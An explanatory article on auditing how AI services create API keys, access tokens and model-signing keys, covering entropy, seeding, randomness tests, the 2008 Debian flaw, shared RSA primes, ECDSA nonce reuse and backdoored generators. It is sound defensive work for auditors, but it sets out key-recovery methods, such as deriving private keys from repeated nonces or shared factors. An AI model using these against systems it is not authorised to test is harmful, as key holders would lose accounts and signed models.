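# Auditing How AI Services Generate API Keys, Access Tokens and Model-Signing Keys

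## The keys and tokens an AI service creates

An AI service runs a model on a company's computers and answers requests over a network. Many of those requests come from other programs, such as a shop's chat window or a script that summarises documents, which cannot log in the way a person does. The service therefore gives each customer a credential, a secret that it accepts as proof of who is asking. The most familiar is the API key, a long string of characters that the customer's program sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service meant for other programs.) Anyone who holds the key can run up charges on the customer's account and, depending on the key's permissions, read the customer's files.

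AI companies create other secrets too. A user who logs in receives a token that represents the login, and a software agent acting for that user may receive one as well. A company that publishes a model for download may sign it with a private key so others can check that nobody has altered the files. Nearly all of these secrets begin as random numbers on a machine that outsiders cannot see, then pass through databases, logs and laptops, most of which are also hidden from outsiders.

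An auditor has to check both that such a secret was unpredictable when it was created and that its holders have kept it private since. A key from a flawless random generator is insecure once a developer has pasted it into public code. A key that never leaked is also insecure if the service computed it from the time of day, because an attacker can repeat the computation. Theft tends to leave traces, such as strange charges or requests from unfamiliar places, but a predictable key looks the same as any other.

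### Four kinds of secret

How a secret can fail depends on how the service makes and checks it. A random API key is the simplest case. The service generates a random string, gives it to the customer and keeps a record, usually a hash, which is a fingerprint that a computer can quickly derive from the string but cannot feasibly reverse. When a request arrives, the service hashes the key sent with it and looks for the result in its database. The string has no meaning of its own, and the key works only until someone deletes its database entry.

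A session identifier works by the same lookup. The service creates one after a login, and the user's browser or app sends it with each later request. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a session secret as one that the checking party issues at login to keep the user logged in for later requests. Users rarely see their session identifiers, so they rarely paste them into code, but a thief who copies one takes over the logged-in session.

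Signed tokens commonly use the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, which has three parts separated by dots: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims (whose token this is, what it permits, when it expires) and a signature over both. The service computes the signature with its token-signing secret. To check a token, it verifies the signature and reads the claims, without needing a database. The token is safe even if its claims are guessable, because nobody can produce the signature without the secret. But anyone who has the secret can make valid tokens for any user, so an operator who leaves a software package's published default secret in place has no protection against forged tokens.

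The code-hosting site GitHub announced that from April 27 it would begin replacing its installation tokens, which automated tools use to act on a customer's code, with signed tokens that do not need to be looked up (GitHub, 2026). It gave speed and reliability under load as its reasons. The new tokens are about 520 characters long, up from 40. The extra characters hold claims and a signature and do not by themselves make the token safer. According to a follow-up notice (GitHub, 2026), signed tokens have two dots after the prefix, while the old opaque tokens have none. An auditor of the old format had to check that each token was generated with good randomness, but an auditor of the new format has to check how GitHub made and guards the signing key. GitHub tells developers that their apps cannot validate the signature and should treat the whole token as an opaque string.

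Signed tokens are also harder to withdraw. A service that never consults a database has no entry to delete, so a stolen token works until it expires, unless the service keeps a list of withdrawn tokens and checks each token against it. The usual remedy is a short lifetime, as in the arrangement that Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes. A customer's program presents a signed JWT from an identity provider the customer already uses, such as a cloud platform. Anthropic checks it against rules the customer has set and returns a short-lived access token. The customer then has no long-lived Anthropic key to lose, but Anthropic's *Authentication* page warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain, such as a static cloud password that can produce identity tokens, can undermine the arrangement.

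A model-signing key is a pair of keys. The publisher signs a list of hashes of the model's files with the private key and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. The publisher never sends the private key to anyone, so people who verify signatures can't forge them. An API key has at least two holders, the customer and (at least when the key is created) the service, whereas only the publisher should hold a private signing key. A stolen API key harms the customer who owned it, but a thief with a model-signing key can pass off altered weights to everyone who trusts the publisher. Some publishers avoid long-lived keys through keyless signing, which uses a new key for each signature.

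Auditors can sometimes tell from the public half of a key pair that the private half was badly made. Sönmez Turan (2021) describes two cases in *NIST SP 800 90 Series*. In 2012, Heninger and colleagues collected certificates from servers across the internet and recovered private keys that devices had created with too little randomness. A year later, Bernstein and colleagues factored 184 distinct keys from Taiwan's national "Citizen Digital Certificate" database because a poor hardware generator had made them weak. Outsiders can't test API keys this way because an API key has no public half.

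### One API key from creation to revocation

When a customer presses a button marked "create key", the service might get 32 bytes from a random generator. Some byte values can't be typed on a keyboard, so the service encodes the bytes as text. The 32 bytes become 64 characters in hexadecimal, which uses 16 symbols, or 43 characters in Base64, which uses 64. Other services instead draw random characters directly from the 62 letters and digits.

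The service then usually adds a fixed prefix. GitHub's older tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, which its secret scanners could not distinguish from the hashes common in code repositories. In 2021, *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats* described the replacement. Every token starts with `gh`, a letter for its type (`ghp` marks a personal access token, `ghs` a server-to-server token) and an underscore. Base64 text does not contain underscores, so the prefix cannot occur in it by chance. The underscore also lets a double click select the whole token. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false alarms down to 0.5%. AI companies also use prefixes. Anthropic's keys begin with `sk-ant-api`, and tokens from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, begin with `hf_`.

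A GitHub token consists of a prefix, 30 random characters and a six-character checksum, which the service computes from the random characters with a standard error-detecting formula called CRC32. The scanning program *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* removes the prefix `ghp_`, confirms that 36 letters and digits remain, recomputes the checksum from the first 30 and compares it with the last six. A random string has a one in 62⁶ chance of passing, or about one in 57 billion. A pass shows only that the string has the right form, because anyone can use the public formula to invent a token with a correct checksum, and revoked tokens still pass.

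The customer now sees the key, often for the only time. OpenAI shows the full secret key only at creation, and a customer who loses it has to make another. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, has the same rule in its *Create a new API key* reference. Afterwards the customer sees only a fragment that identifies the key but can't be used in its place, such as `sk-ant-api03-R2D...igAA`, the sample in Anthropic's *Retrieve API Key (Admin API)*. For its administrators' keys, OpenAI returns a redacted value and the time of last use, which helps an auditor find keys that nobody needs any more.

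A key also receives permissions and sometimes an expiry date. Anthropic ties its newer keys to a person or to a service account, which is an identity for a program, and a key stops working when the organisation removes that identity. Older workspace keys keep working after their creators are removed. Customers can set a key to expire after three hours, a day, a week, 30 days or a custom period, or never, and cannot change this later. They can re-enable a disabled Anthropic key but cannot restore a deleted one.

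Third parties can sometimes trigger the revocation of a key or token. According to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, GitHub scans public code for Claude keys and reports them to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can submit it to a public address. If the token is live, it stops working everywhere at once. The address returns the same response whether or not the token existed, so a thief cannot use it to check which stolen strings are real tokens.

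### Entropy, and where it comes from

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits: a secret with *n* bits is as hard to guess as the outcome of *n* fair coin flips. There is more than one way to compute it, and the choice matters. Let a secret take each possible value *x* with probability *p(x)*. Then

Shannon entropy = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*

min-entropy = −log₂ (the largest *p(x)*)

Shannon entropy is an average over all possible values, while min-entropy depends only on the most likely one. Sönmez Turan gives an example in which the two differ widely. A faulty generator produces a 128-bit key that is all zeros half of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the remaining 2¹²⁸ − 1 keys. The zero key contributes ½ × 1 bit to the Shannon entropy, and the other keys together contribute about ½ × 129 bits, for a total of about 65 bits. The min-entropy is only −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, because an attacker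 who tries the zero key first succeeds half the time. NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random generators because attackers start with the most likely guess.

When every value is equally likely the two formulas agree, and entropy becomes a matter of counting.

| Random part | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 32 × 8 bits | 256 bits |
| 32 letters and digits | 32 × log₂ 62, or 32 × 5.954 | about 190 bits |
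| 30 letters and digits (GitHub since 2021) | 30 × 5.954 | about 178 bits |
| 40 hexadecimal characters (GitHub before 2021) | 40 × 4 | 160 bits |
| Version-4 UUID | 128 bits, of which the format fixes 6 | 122 bits |

A UUID, or universally unique identifier, is a standard label that programs give to records, and developers sometimes use one as a secret. A fixed prefix adds no entropy to a token, because a character that is always the same has probability 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. A checksum adds none either, since anyone who has the random part can compute it. Because of its prefix and checksum, a 40-character GitHub token has about 178 bits of entropy, compared with 238 for 40 random letters and digits.

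Such counts are upper limits, reached only if the service drew every character evenly and independently. Computers are bad at producing randomness, so a service normally relies on a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG), an algorithm that stretches a short unpredictable starting value, the seed, into as much output as anyone needs. Nobody can tell the output from true randomness without the seed, but anyone who has the seed can reproduce it exactly. The output can therefore never be more unpredictable than the seed. If a program seeds its generator with a 32-bit number, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different keys, however long and random they look. With the ordinary generators that programmers use for games and simulations, an observer who sees enough output can also often work out the rest.

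The seed has to come from something physical or at least irregular. NIST's standards call this the entropy source and treat it as a separate component. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, by Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, sets out how to design and test one. Some sources are dedicated circuits that engineers can model accurately. Others gather irregularities from the system, such as the timing of disk accesses, and behave differently on every platform. A source may also be predictable just after a restart, which is a problem for cloud services that frequently start new machines.

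Entropy is a property of the process that generates a key. A fair six-digit draw is as likely to produce 000000 as any other string, and a string that looks random may come from a ten-bit seed. Sönmez Turan writes that no set of statistical tests can measure the entropy of an arbitrary sequence, and that it is better to understand the entropy source, model it, and use tests to check the model.

### The odds of a successful guess

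An attacker who guesses keys does not care whose key comes up. Suppose that a service has *N* live keys, each with *n* bits of entropy, and that the attacker makes *G* different guesses. Each guess has a chance of *N*/2ⁿ of matching some live key, so the chance of at least one hit is about

*N* × *G* / 2ⁿ

as long as the result is much smaller than 1. If the keys are not equally likely, min-entropy takes the place of *n*, and the formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance.

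GitHub created more than 18,000 personal access tokens on its busiest days in 2021, and a year at 18,000 a day comes to about 6.6 million tokens. If all of them were live and an attacker sent a million guesses a second for a year without GitHub stopping it, the attacker would make about 3 × 10¹³ guesses. With 178 random bits per token, the chance of a single hit would be around 5 × 10⁻³⁴. With the 122 random bits of a UUID, it would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is still negligible. With 64 bits, the attacker should expect to find about eleven working tokens. If the tokens came from a generator with a 32-bit seed, roughly one guess in 650 would succeed, so the attacker would find a working token almost immediately.

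Beyond about 120 bits, extra length adds very little security, and an auditor should worry much less about a key's length than about its seed. An attacker can't feasibly guess a 178-bit token by trying strings, but one who knows that the seed was a timestamp has far fewer candidates to try.

The limit on *G* also depends on where the attacker can test guesses. Each guess against a live service requires a request, and the service can slow or block the sender. A thief who has copied the database of hashes can test guesses on private hardware. For passwords, NIST therefore requires a salt, which is a random value mixed into each hash, and a deliberately slow hashing scheme. The slower hashing delays the thief, which matters because people choose poor passwords. For look-up secrets, such as printed recovery codes, NIST requires an approved random generator and storage in hashed form. API keys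 fall outside both rules, but a long random key resembles a look-up secret more than a password. Even at 10¹⁵ guesses a second for a year, the chance of matching any of 6.6 million hashes of 178-bit tokens is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A fast hash is enough for a key like that, but no hash can protect a key generated from a 32-bit seed.

Weak token-signing secrets are especially dangerous. In one common form of JWT, the service signs and checks tokens with the same secret, so anyone with a valid token, which includes every user, can test guesses at that secret offline, with no rate limit. One correct guess gives access to every account. A phrase that an administrator made up might survive for years as a login password if attempts are limited, but it is a poor choice for a signing secret.

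### What the AI companies publish

A customer cannot tell how much entropy a key has by looking at it, and the large providers' customer documentation has almost nothing on how they generate keys. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* covers what customers should do with keys after receiving them, including separate keys for each person, expiry dates, rotation, spending limits and restrictions by network address. Anthropic's and Hugging Face's guides cover much the same. None of the three specifies the generator, the source of its seed or the number of random characters, or describes how the company stores its own copy of the key. Audit reports that companies show to customers in confidence may include more detail.

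Google comes closest to explaining how it generates keys, but its documentation is still vague. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* describes the key as "an encrypted string", and its *REST Resource* reference describes it as "an encrypted and signed value". Taken literally, this would make a Google key something like a signed token: its security would depend on keys that Google holds, and the individual string might need no randomness of its own. But Google does not explain what it encrypts or with what, and the words may refer only to storage. The sample key has 35 characters after its opening `AIza`, from an alphabet of 64, so it can contain at most 210 bits of randomness, but its length does not establish a minimum. The same reference gives each key a version-4 UUID, which is only a public identifier and grants no access, so its 122 random bits do not measure the key's strength. Google's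 instructions for its Gemini models do not explain how it generates keys either, although they announce a new type tied to a service account. That change followed the discovery, described in Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), that old public keys had gained access to Gemini.

| Company | Can the customer retrieve the full key later? | How the company makes the random part | How the company stores the key |
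|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No statement | No statement |
| Anthropic | Not through its API, which returns a fragment | No statement | No statement |
| Google Cloud | Yes | "Encrypted and signed value"; nothing on randomness | Recoverable; no further detail |
| Hugging Face | No statement | No statement | No statement |

A service that can show a customer the same key twice must be storing more than a hash of it. Google Cloud, for example, has a method that returns the full key string to anyone with the right permission, long after creation, so Google must either store the key in a recoverable form or be able to compute it again. A key that appears only once is weak evidence about storage, because the company could be storing a hash or could be keeping every key in plain text and declining to show it again.

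## What tests on finished keys can prove

The large AI providers publish almost nothing about how they generate keys, but anyone with an account can create some and examine them. Such tests can sometimes prove that a generator is bad but never that it is good, because entropy is a property of the generating process and cannot be determined from the finished characters.

Suppose a service picks a 32-bit seed and expands it into keys with ChaCha20, a cipher often used as a secure random generator. The keys pass every ordinary test of randomness. But an attacker who knows the design can run ChaCha20 from each of the 4.3 billion possible seeds, which takes 72 minutes at a million seeds a second, and find every key that the service could issue first after a restart. An auditor could expose the fault with the same search, but only after learning which algorithm the service uses and where its seeds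 come from. Keys made by hashing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with SHA-256, a standard hash function, would also pass the tests, even though they have no entropy.

### Statistical tests

The best-known collection of tests is NIST's SP 800-22, in which Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) describe 15 ways of comparing a sequence of bits with what fair coin flips would give. The simplest, the monobit test, counts ones and zeros. If the two counts in a sequence of *n* bits differ by *D*, the auditor computes

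*z* = |*D*| / √*n*

*P* = erfc(*z* / √2)

where erfc is a standard function that gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. The result, the P-value, is the probability that a perfect generator would produce a sequence at least as lopsided. In a million bits, or about 4,000 API keys of 32 bytes, 501,000 ones give a P-value of 0.046 and 502,000 ones give 0.00006. With the threshold of 0.01 in TU Graz's *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022), the auditor would accept the first sequence as random and reject the second.

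The threshold controls only how often a perfect generator fails a given test, which is one time in a hundred. If the 15 tests were independent, about 14% of a perfect generator's sequences would fail at least one. The chance of accepting a bad generator depends on what is wrong with it, so no general figure exists.

In *A PRNG Shootout*, Vigna describes a family of very fast generators that pass every test he knows of, and warns that none is cryptographically secure. One of them, `xoshiro256**`, keeps four 64-bit words in memory and computes each output from one of those words using reversible steps. Four consecutive outputs are enough to work out all four words. If a service used this generator to make 32-byte keys, each key would contain four outputs, so a customer who received one could compute the keys issued next, until the service reseeded the generator.

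Some faults that tests catch are nearly harmless. Programmers often turn a random byte into one of the 62 letters and digits by dividing by 62 and keeping the remainder. A byte has 256 values, which is four times 62 plus eight, so eight of the characters each come up five times in 256 and the other 54 come up four times. In 10,000 characters, or about 330 tokens with 30 random characters each, the eight favoured characters would appear about 1,560 times instead of 1,290, and a frequency count would show it. Yet the min-entropy of each token falls only from about 178 bits to 170. The same count would not detect that tokens came from a generator with a 32-bit seed, which is a much more serious fault.

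NIST has become firmer about these limits. Rukhin and colleagues wrote in its 2010 document on statistical tests that no set of such tests can certify a generator, and that testing is no substitute for cryptanalysis. In April 2022, after a public review, NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". It had not begun a draft by then, and its *News & Updates* announcements from late June to late October 2026 do not include one. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, also found imprecise probability constants, wrong example calculations and inconsistent test descriptions in the 2010 edition. According to Saarinen, NIST had earlier adopted four simple output tests, including the monobit test, in FIPS 140-1, its 1994 standard for cryptographic equipment, and dropped them in 2001.

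Hardware generators have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (2026) reports a warning from the European standards body ETSI that quantum random number generators can pass statistical tests and still give an attacker clues about future output. Sensors and power supplies add their own noise, some of it predictable. ETSI advises understanding the device, monitoring it while it runs and recording which software was running when it produced each batch of numbers. Laboratories that validate entropy sources can learn more than a customer because they examine the raw noise before an algorithm has processed it. Output tests also work well on passwords written by language models.

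### Counting repeats

A more useful test for a customer is to create many keys and look for two that are the same. Suppose the generator can produce 2ᵇ different keys, all equally likely, and the auditor creates *k* of them. That makes about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ᵇ, so the auditor should expect about

*k*² / 2ᵇ⁺¹

repeats. If that number is *m*, the chance of seeing no repeat at all is about e⁻ᵐ. The table gives both figures for an auditor who creates 2²⁰ keys, a little over a million.

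| Size of the key space | Expected repeats | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 128 | practically zero |
| 36 bits | 8 | 0.03% |
| 37 bits | 4 | 2% |
| 39 bits | 1 | 37% |
| 42 bits | 0.125 | 88% |
| 64 bits | 0.00000003 | practically 100% |

Finding no repeats among a million keys is therefore good evidence against a key space of 37 bits or fewer, but weak evidence against one of 39 bits. Even one repeat is very strong evidence against a claim of 178 random bits per key, because a service with that much randomness would essentially never produce one.

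The test quickly becomes impractical, since every two extra bits double the number of keys needed. To rule out a 64-bit space with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about ten billion keys, which would take more than 300 years to collect at one a second. The service could do somewhat better by checking every key it has issued for duplicates, but even a year of GitHub's tokens, estimated above at 6.6 million, would only be enough to rule out spaces of up to about 43 bits.

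The formula also assumes that the generator draws each key afresh. If a service seeds a CSPRNG once with 32 bits and reads every key from that stream, the keys won't repeat however many the auditor creates, but an attacker who finds the seed can compute them all. To detect this, the auditor would have to collect keys from many restarts or many machines. A clock-based seed is even harder to detect. A program that seeds itself with the current microsecond may never produce the same key twice, but an attacker who knows within a minute when it created a key has only 60 million candidates to try.

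### The Debian flaw of 2008

For about 18 months, Debian, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, generated keys that looked normal but came from a tiny set. In September 2006, Debian's maintainers of the OpenSSL cryptographic library changed its code to silence a warning from a memory-checking tool. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain in *When Private Keys are Public* that the function that mixes unpredictable bytes into the internal pool of OpenSSL's generator still mixed in the number of bytes after the change, but no longer the bytes themselves. Almost the only thing that still varied between runs was the process ID, a number below 32,768 that the operating system assigns to each running program.

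The Debian Wiki counts 32,767 possible streams of random numbers on each of three kinds of processor, or 98,301 in all. Yilek and colleagues also allowed for OpenSSL's randomness file, an optional file whose contents the program adds to its pool. The keys differed depending on whether this file was present, missing under an older version of OpenSSL, or missing under a newer one. Yilek and colleagues therefore counted 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys for each key size, which gives a 2,048-bit RSA key about 18 bits of entropy. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days, then look up any server's public key among them to find the private one.

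In early May 2008, before the flaw was announced, some GitHub users found that they could open other people's repositories. Matt Palmer had recently changed how GitHub looked up users' SSH keys, the key pairs with which they log in to send code. Palmer (2024) recalls in *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* that the team suspected the new lookup code until they discovered that two users who did not know each other had the same key. They then found a second pair of users who shared a different key. All these users said they ran Debian or its relative Ubuntu. The team had got no further when Debian published its advisory on 13 May. The flaw left 32,767 possible keys for each type of machine, so among a little over 200 users on the same type, there was an even chance that two had the same key.

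An auditor with a single Debian machine could easily have missed the flaw. Linux hands out process IDs mostly in order, so someone who generated 10,000 keys in a row would have got 10,000 different keys. The repeats appeared when many people's keys were collected in one database.

Once the flaw was public, testing only required comparing keys with a list, and such tests still find affected keys. For *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024), Böck collected 355,055 RSA keys that organisations use to sign their email and found 855 from the Debian set, including keys for Cisco and Oracle. Of those, 777 were copies of one key, most of them traceable to a single email company. Böck's tool *badkeys* (2024) checks public keys for this flaw and several others, though Böck cautions that no such tool can find every weak key.

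### Factors shared between RSA keys

An auditor can learn more from public keys than from API keys. An RSA public key contains a modulus, the product of two large primes that the owner keeps secret. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from a well-made modulus of normal size. But if two moduli share one prime, anyone can find it by using Euclid's algorithm to compute their greatest common divisor. For 187 and 253, the steps are 253 − 187 = 66, 187 − 2 × 66 = 55 and 66 − 55 = 11. Since 11 divides 55 exactly, it is the shared prime. Dividing each modulus by 11 gives the other primes, 17 and 23.

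Checking two 1,024-bit moduli for a shared prime takes microseconds. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) checked 11,170,883 distinct moduli, most of them from their own scan of the internet. Comparing them pair by pair would have taken 30 years. Instead, they multiplied all the moduli together and used remainders of the product to test each modulus against all the others at once, which took 5.5 hours on one processor core. They found shared primes in 16,717 keys, which gave them the private keys of 64,081 web servers and other machines that use the same encryption, 0.5% of those they had reached.

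Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues did similar work independently in the same year. In *Public Keys*, they reported factoring 12,934 of 6,386,984 distinct moduli (0.2%). One prime appeared in 4,627 different moduli. Another group consisted of all 36 possible products of two different primes from a set of nine. Heninger and colleagues traced a group with the same pattern to IBM's remote-management cards. Lenstra and colleagues observed that the weakness appeared only when keys were compared, because each key looked sound on its own. They guessed, on what they called vague arguments, that some of the devices had used about 32 bits of entropy.

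Heninger and colleagues then reproduced the failure. They disabled some of the entropy sources in a Linux system to imitate a cheap device without a working clock, and started it 1,000 times. At the point when the login server normally reads its seed, the operating system's random output was entirely predictable. In an ordinary start, Linux did not mix fresh entropy into that output until 66 seconds had passed, well after the login server had started. Two devices could therefore begin with the same state and generate the same first prime. If the clock then advanced to a new second, OpenSSL mixed the new time into its pool, and the devices' second primes differed.

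Linux developers patched that weakness, but in 2016 *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, still reported 313,000 factorable keys out of 81 million, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. Nearly all the weak keys found in 2012 came from routers, firewalls and similar equipment, and few came from banks. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) explains that special hardware usually generates a bank's keys, though the Taiwanese keys factored in that study also came from special hardware.

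A scan of this kind gives strong evidence of a flaw when it finds a shared prime. Heninger and colleagues recommend treating every device of a model as suspect once one unit has produced a shared prime. A clean result proves little, because two keys from a weak generator may have no prime in common, or the matching key may be missing from the collection. Keys for ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, each have only one secret number and no factors to share, so an auditor can look only for exact duplicates.

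### Repeated nonces in signatures

An ECDSA signature gives an auditor another chance to catch a bad generator, this time while the key is in use. For each signature the signer needs a fresh secret random number, the nonce *k*. From *k* alone the signer computes a public number *r*. With the private key *x* and the hash *h* of the message, the signer then computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *x* × *r*) mod *q*

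and publishes *r* and *s*. Here *q* is a fixed large prime, "mod *q*" means keeping the remainder after division by *q*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*. One equation with two unknowns, *k* and *x*, gives nothing away. But if the signer uses the same *k* for a second message, *r* comes out the same, which anyone can see, and there are now two equations. Subtracting one from the other removes *x*:

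*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) (*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *q*

*x* = *r*⁻¹ (*k* × *s*₁ − *h*₁) mod *q*

As a small example, let *q* = 11, *x* = 7, *k* = 3 and *r* = 5. Messages with hashes 2 and 6 then have *s* values of 5 and 10. An observer computes *k* = (2 − 6)(5 − 10)⁻¹ = 7 × 2 = 14, which is 3 mod 11. The private key is then *x* = 5⁻¹ × (3 × 5 − 2) = 9 × 2 = 18, which is 7 mod 11.

Heninger and colleagues used the same equations for DSA, the older scheme on which ECDSA is modelled. They collected 9,114,925 signatures from login servers, found 4,365 whose *r* matched another signature's, and computed 281 private keys used by 105,728 machines. They had at most two signatures from each machine and called their count an extreme lower bound. An attacker who can predict *k* for one signature can also compute *x* from the second formula, even if the nonce never repeats. The Debian project therefore told users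 to treat a DSA key as compromised if they had used it on an affected machine, even if they had generated it elsewhere.

A company that publishes AI models signs far less often than a login server, perhaps once per release. Twenty signatures give only 190 pairs to compare. If the company's nonces came from a generator with only 32,768 possible values, as Debian's had, the chance of a visible repeat would be only about 0.6%. With a 32-bit generator, it would be about one in 23 million. Keyless signing gives an auditor even less to compare, because each key signs once. An auditor can still, with little effort, check the publisher's public key against known weak keys and, if it is an RSA key, against collected moduli, but neither check is likely to find anything.

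### Generators with a trapdoor

The tests so far assume that a weak generator is an accident. Someone who weakens a generator on purpose can make sure that only they can exploit it. The simplest method is to encrypt a counter with a secret key and use the results as API keys. Whoever holds the secret key can compute every API key, but anyone else sees strings that are indistinguishable from random ones. Creating more API keys will not help an auditor, because the encrypted values never repeat.

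The best-known suspect is Dual EC, a generator that NIST included in its 2006 standard. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret state *s*. At each step it outputs the x-coordinate of the point *sQ*, minus its first 16 bits, and takes the x-coordinate of *sP* as the next state. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points could have arranged that *P* = *dQ* for a number *d* known only to them. That person could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

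*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which contains the next state, and with it all later output. Nobody else can feasibly work out *d* from the two points. Cryptographers had already found a slight statistical bias in Dual EC's output, but it came from dropping too few bits and revealed nothing about *d*. NIST removed the generator in 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, as Dark Reading (2014) reported.

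In the same year Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, showed that the danger extends well beyond one generator. They considered an agency that replaces the encryption program on someone's computer with its own version. Each time the user encrypts a message, the substitute program tries random values until a bit computed from the encrypted message with the agency's key equals the next bit of the user's key. The message decrypts normally, and to anyone without the agency's key the output looks like the original program's. The agency collects about one bit per message, so a 128-bit key takes about 128 messages. A signing program that derived its nonces from an agency's key could do more damage faster, because the agency could compute a publisher's model-signing key from a single published signature.

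Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway recommend encryption schemes in which each message has only one valid result, so that a malicious program has no random choice to exploit. Signature schemes can similarly compute the nonce from the message and the private key. The publisher can then sign the same file with two independent programs and check that the signatures match, though an outsider without the private key cannot. This method does not work for API keys, which are entirely random and so have no correct value to compare them with.

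## Key-generation protocols that an outsider can check

An auditor who cannot judge a finished key can ask that a second party supply part of its randomness and be able to check that the key used it. A broken random number generator on the device then does much less harm. Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues (2013) designed such a protocol for key pairs in *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation*, and they call the second party an entropy authority. A university, a certificate authority or a company's IT department could run one as a web service, which a device would contact when it creates its key.

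They considered and rejected simpler remedies. If a server only handed out random numbers, nobody could tell who was at fault for a weak key, since the device might have ignored the numbers. If devices checked a public database for duplicates and generated a new key when they found one, weak keys would be unique but no harder to guess.

### An elliptic-curve key, step by step

An elliptic-curve private key is a number *x* below a fixed large prime *q*. The public key is *xG*, a fixed public point *G* added to itself *x* times, and nobody knows a practical way to compute *x* from *xG*. Adding two such points gives the point for the sum of their numbers, so *uG* + *vG* = (*u* + *v*)*G*. The protocol also uses a second public point, *H*, chosen so that nobody knows which multiple of *G* it is.

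1. The device picks a secret number *u* and a blinding number *r*, and sends the authority the point *C* = *uG* + *rH*. This is a commitment. It hides *u* if *r* is random, but the device cannot later pretend that it contained a different number.
2. The authority picks a random number *v* and sends it to the device.
3. The device computes its private key, *x* = *u* + *v* mod *q*, and sends the authority the public key *A* = *xG* with a proof that it followed the rules.
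4. The authority checks the proof, signs *A* and returns the signature.

The proof has to show that the device knows numbers *u* and *r* for which

*C* = *uG* + *rH* and *A* − *vG* = *uG*

without giving either number away. The device picks two more random numbers, *s* and *t*, and computes the points *S* = *sG* and *T* = *sG* + *tH*. It hashes these with the other public values to get a number *c*, then computes *z* = *s* + *cu* and *w* = *t* + *cr*, both mod *q*. The authority checks that

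*zG* = *S* + *c*(*A* − *vG*)

*zG* + *wH* = *T* + *cC*

A device without *u* and *r* could not produce a matching *z* and *w*, because it cannot control the hash. The authority cannot extract *u* from *z* because *s* masks *u*. For a 224-bit key and a 256-bit hash, the proof is 88 bytes.

The device has to commit to *u* before it sees *v*. Otherwise it could choose any private key *x* and set *u* = *x* − *v*. Once *u* is fixed, a random *v* makes every private key equally likely. For example, if *q* were 11 and a broken device always picked *u* = 4, the eleven possible values of *v* would give eleven different private keys, each equally likely.

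### What the authority's signature guarantees

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues prove that the private key is uniformly random if either the device or the authority is honest and has good randomness, even if the other is malicious. If that party is the device, the authority also learns nothing about the private key beyond what anyone can learn from the public key.

The proofs assume that no attacker sees the exchange in which the authority sends *v*. A device without entropy always responds the same way to the same messages, so anyone who recorded them could replay the process to compute the key. Such a device also cannot set up a secure encrypted connection to hide *v*. Using several authorities reduces the risk, because an eavesdropper would have to observe every exchange.

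The authority knows *v*, which matters if the device's generator is weak. Suppose *u* came from a generator with only 32,768 possible outputs, like Debian's in 2008. The authority could try each possible *u* until *uG* equaled *A* − *vG*, and would then have the private key. Its signature therefore shows that strangers cannot guess the key, but a user still has to trust the authority if the device's generator is weak.

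The signature also does not cover anything that happens after the key is generated. The device could publish the private key, or its manufacturer could copy one key into thousands of devices. About 5% of the servers that offered encrypted connections in 2012 used such factory-installed keys. The protocol does not cover the nonces that an ECDSA key later needs for signing, either.

The protocol adds little overhead. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues timed it on three machines, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds for each round trip to the authority.

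| Machine | Elliptic-curve key, normal | With the protocol | RSA key, normal | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 home router | 0.35 s | 1.54 s | 50.5 s | 104.5 s |
| Laptop | 0.014 s | 0.65 s | 0.41 s | 2.05 s |
| Workstation | 0.003 s | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 1.22 s |

The authority uses less than a second of processor time per key. The extended version of the paper is the one to implement, because the conference version had an error in the elliptic-curve protocol and its proof.

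### RSA keys and malicious devices

RSA is harder because the secret numbers have to be prime, and the sum of two random numbers usually isn't. In the RSA version, the device adds the authority's numbers to its own and searches upwards from each sum for the nearest suitable prime. It then sends the authority the distance from each sum to its prime, and the authority rejects any distance above about 65,000. Without that limit, a device could cancel out the authority's contribution. The distances reveal a few bits about the primes, too few to help the authority factor the key.

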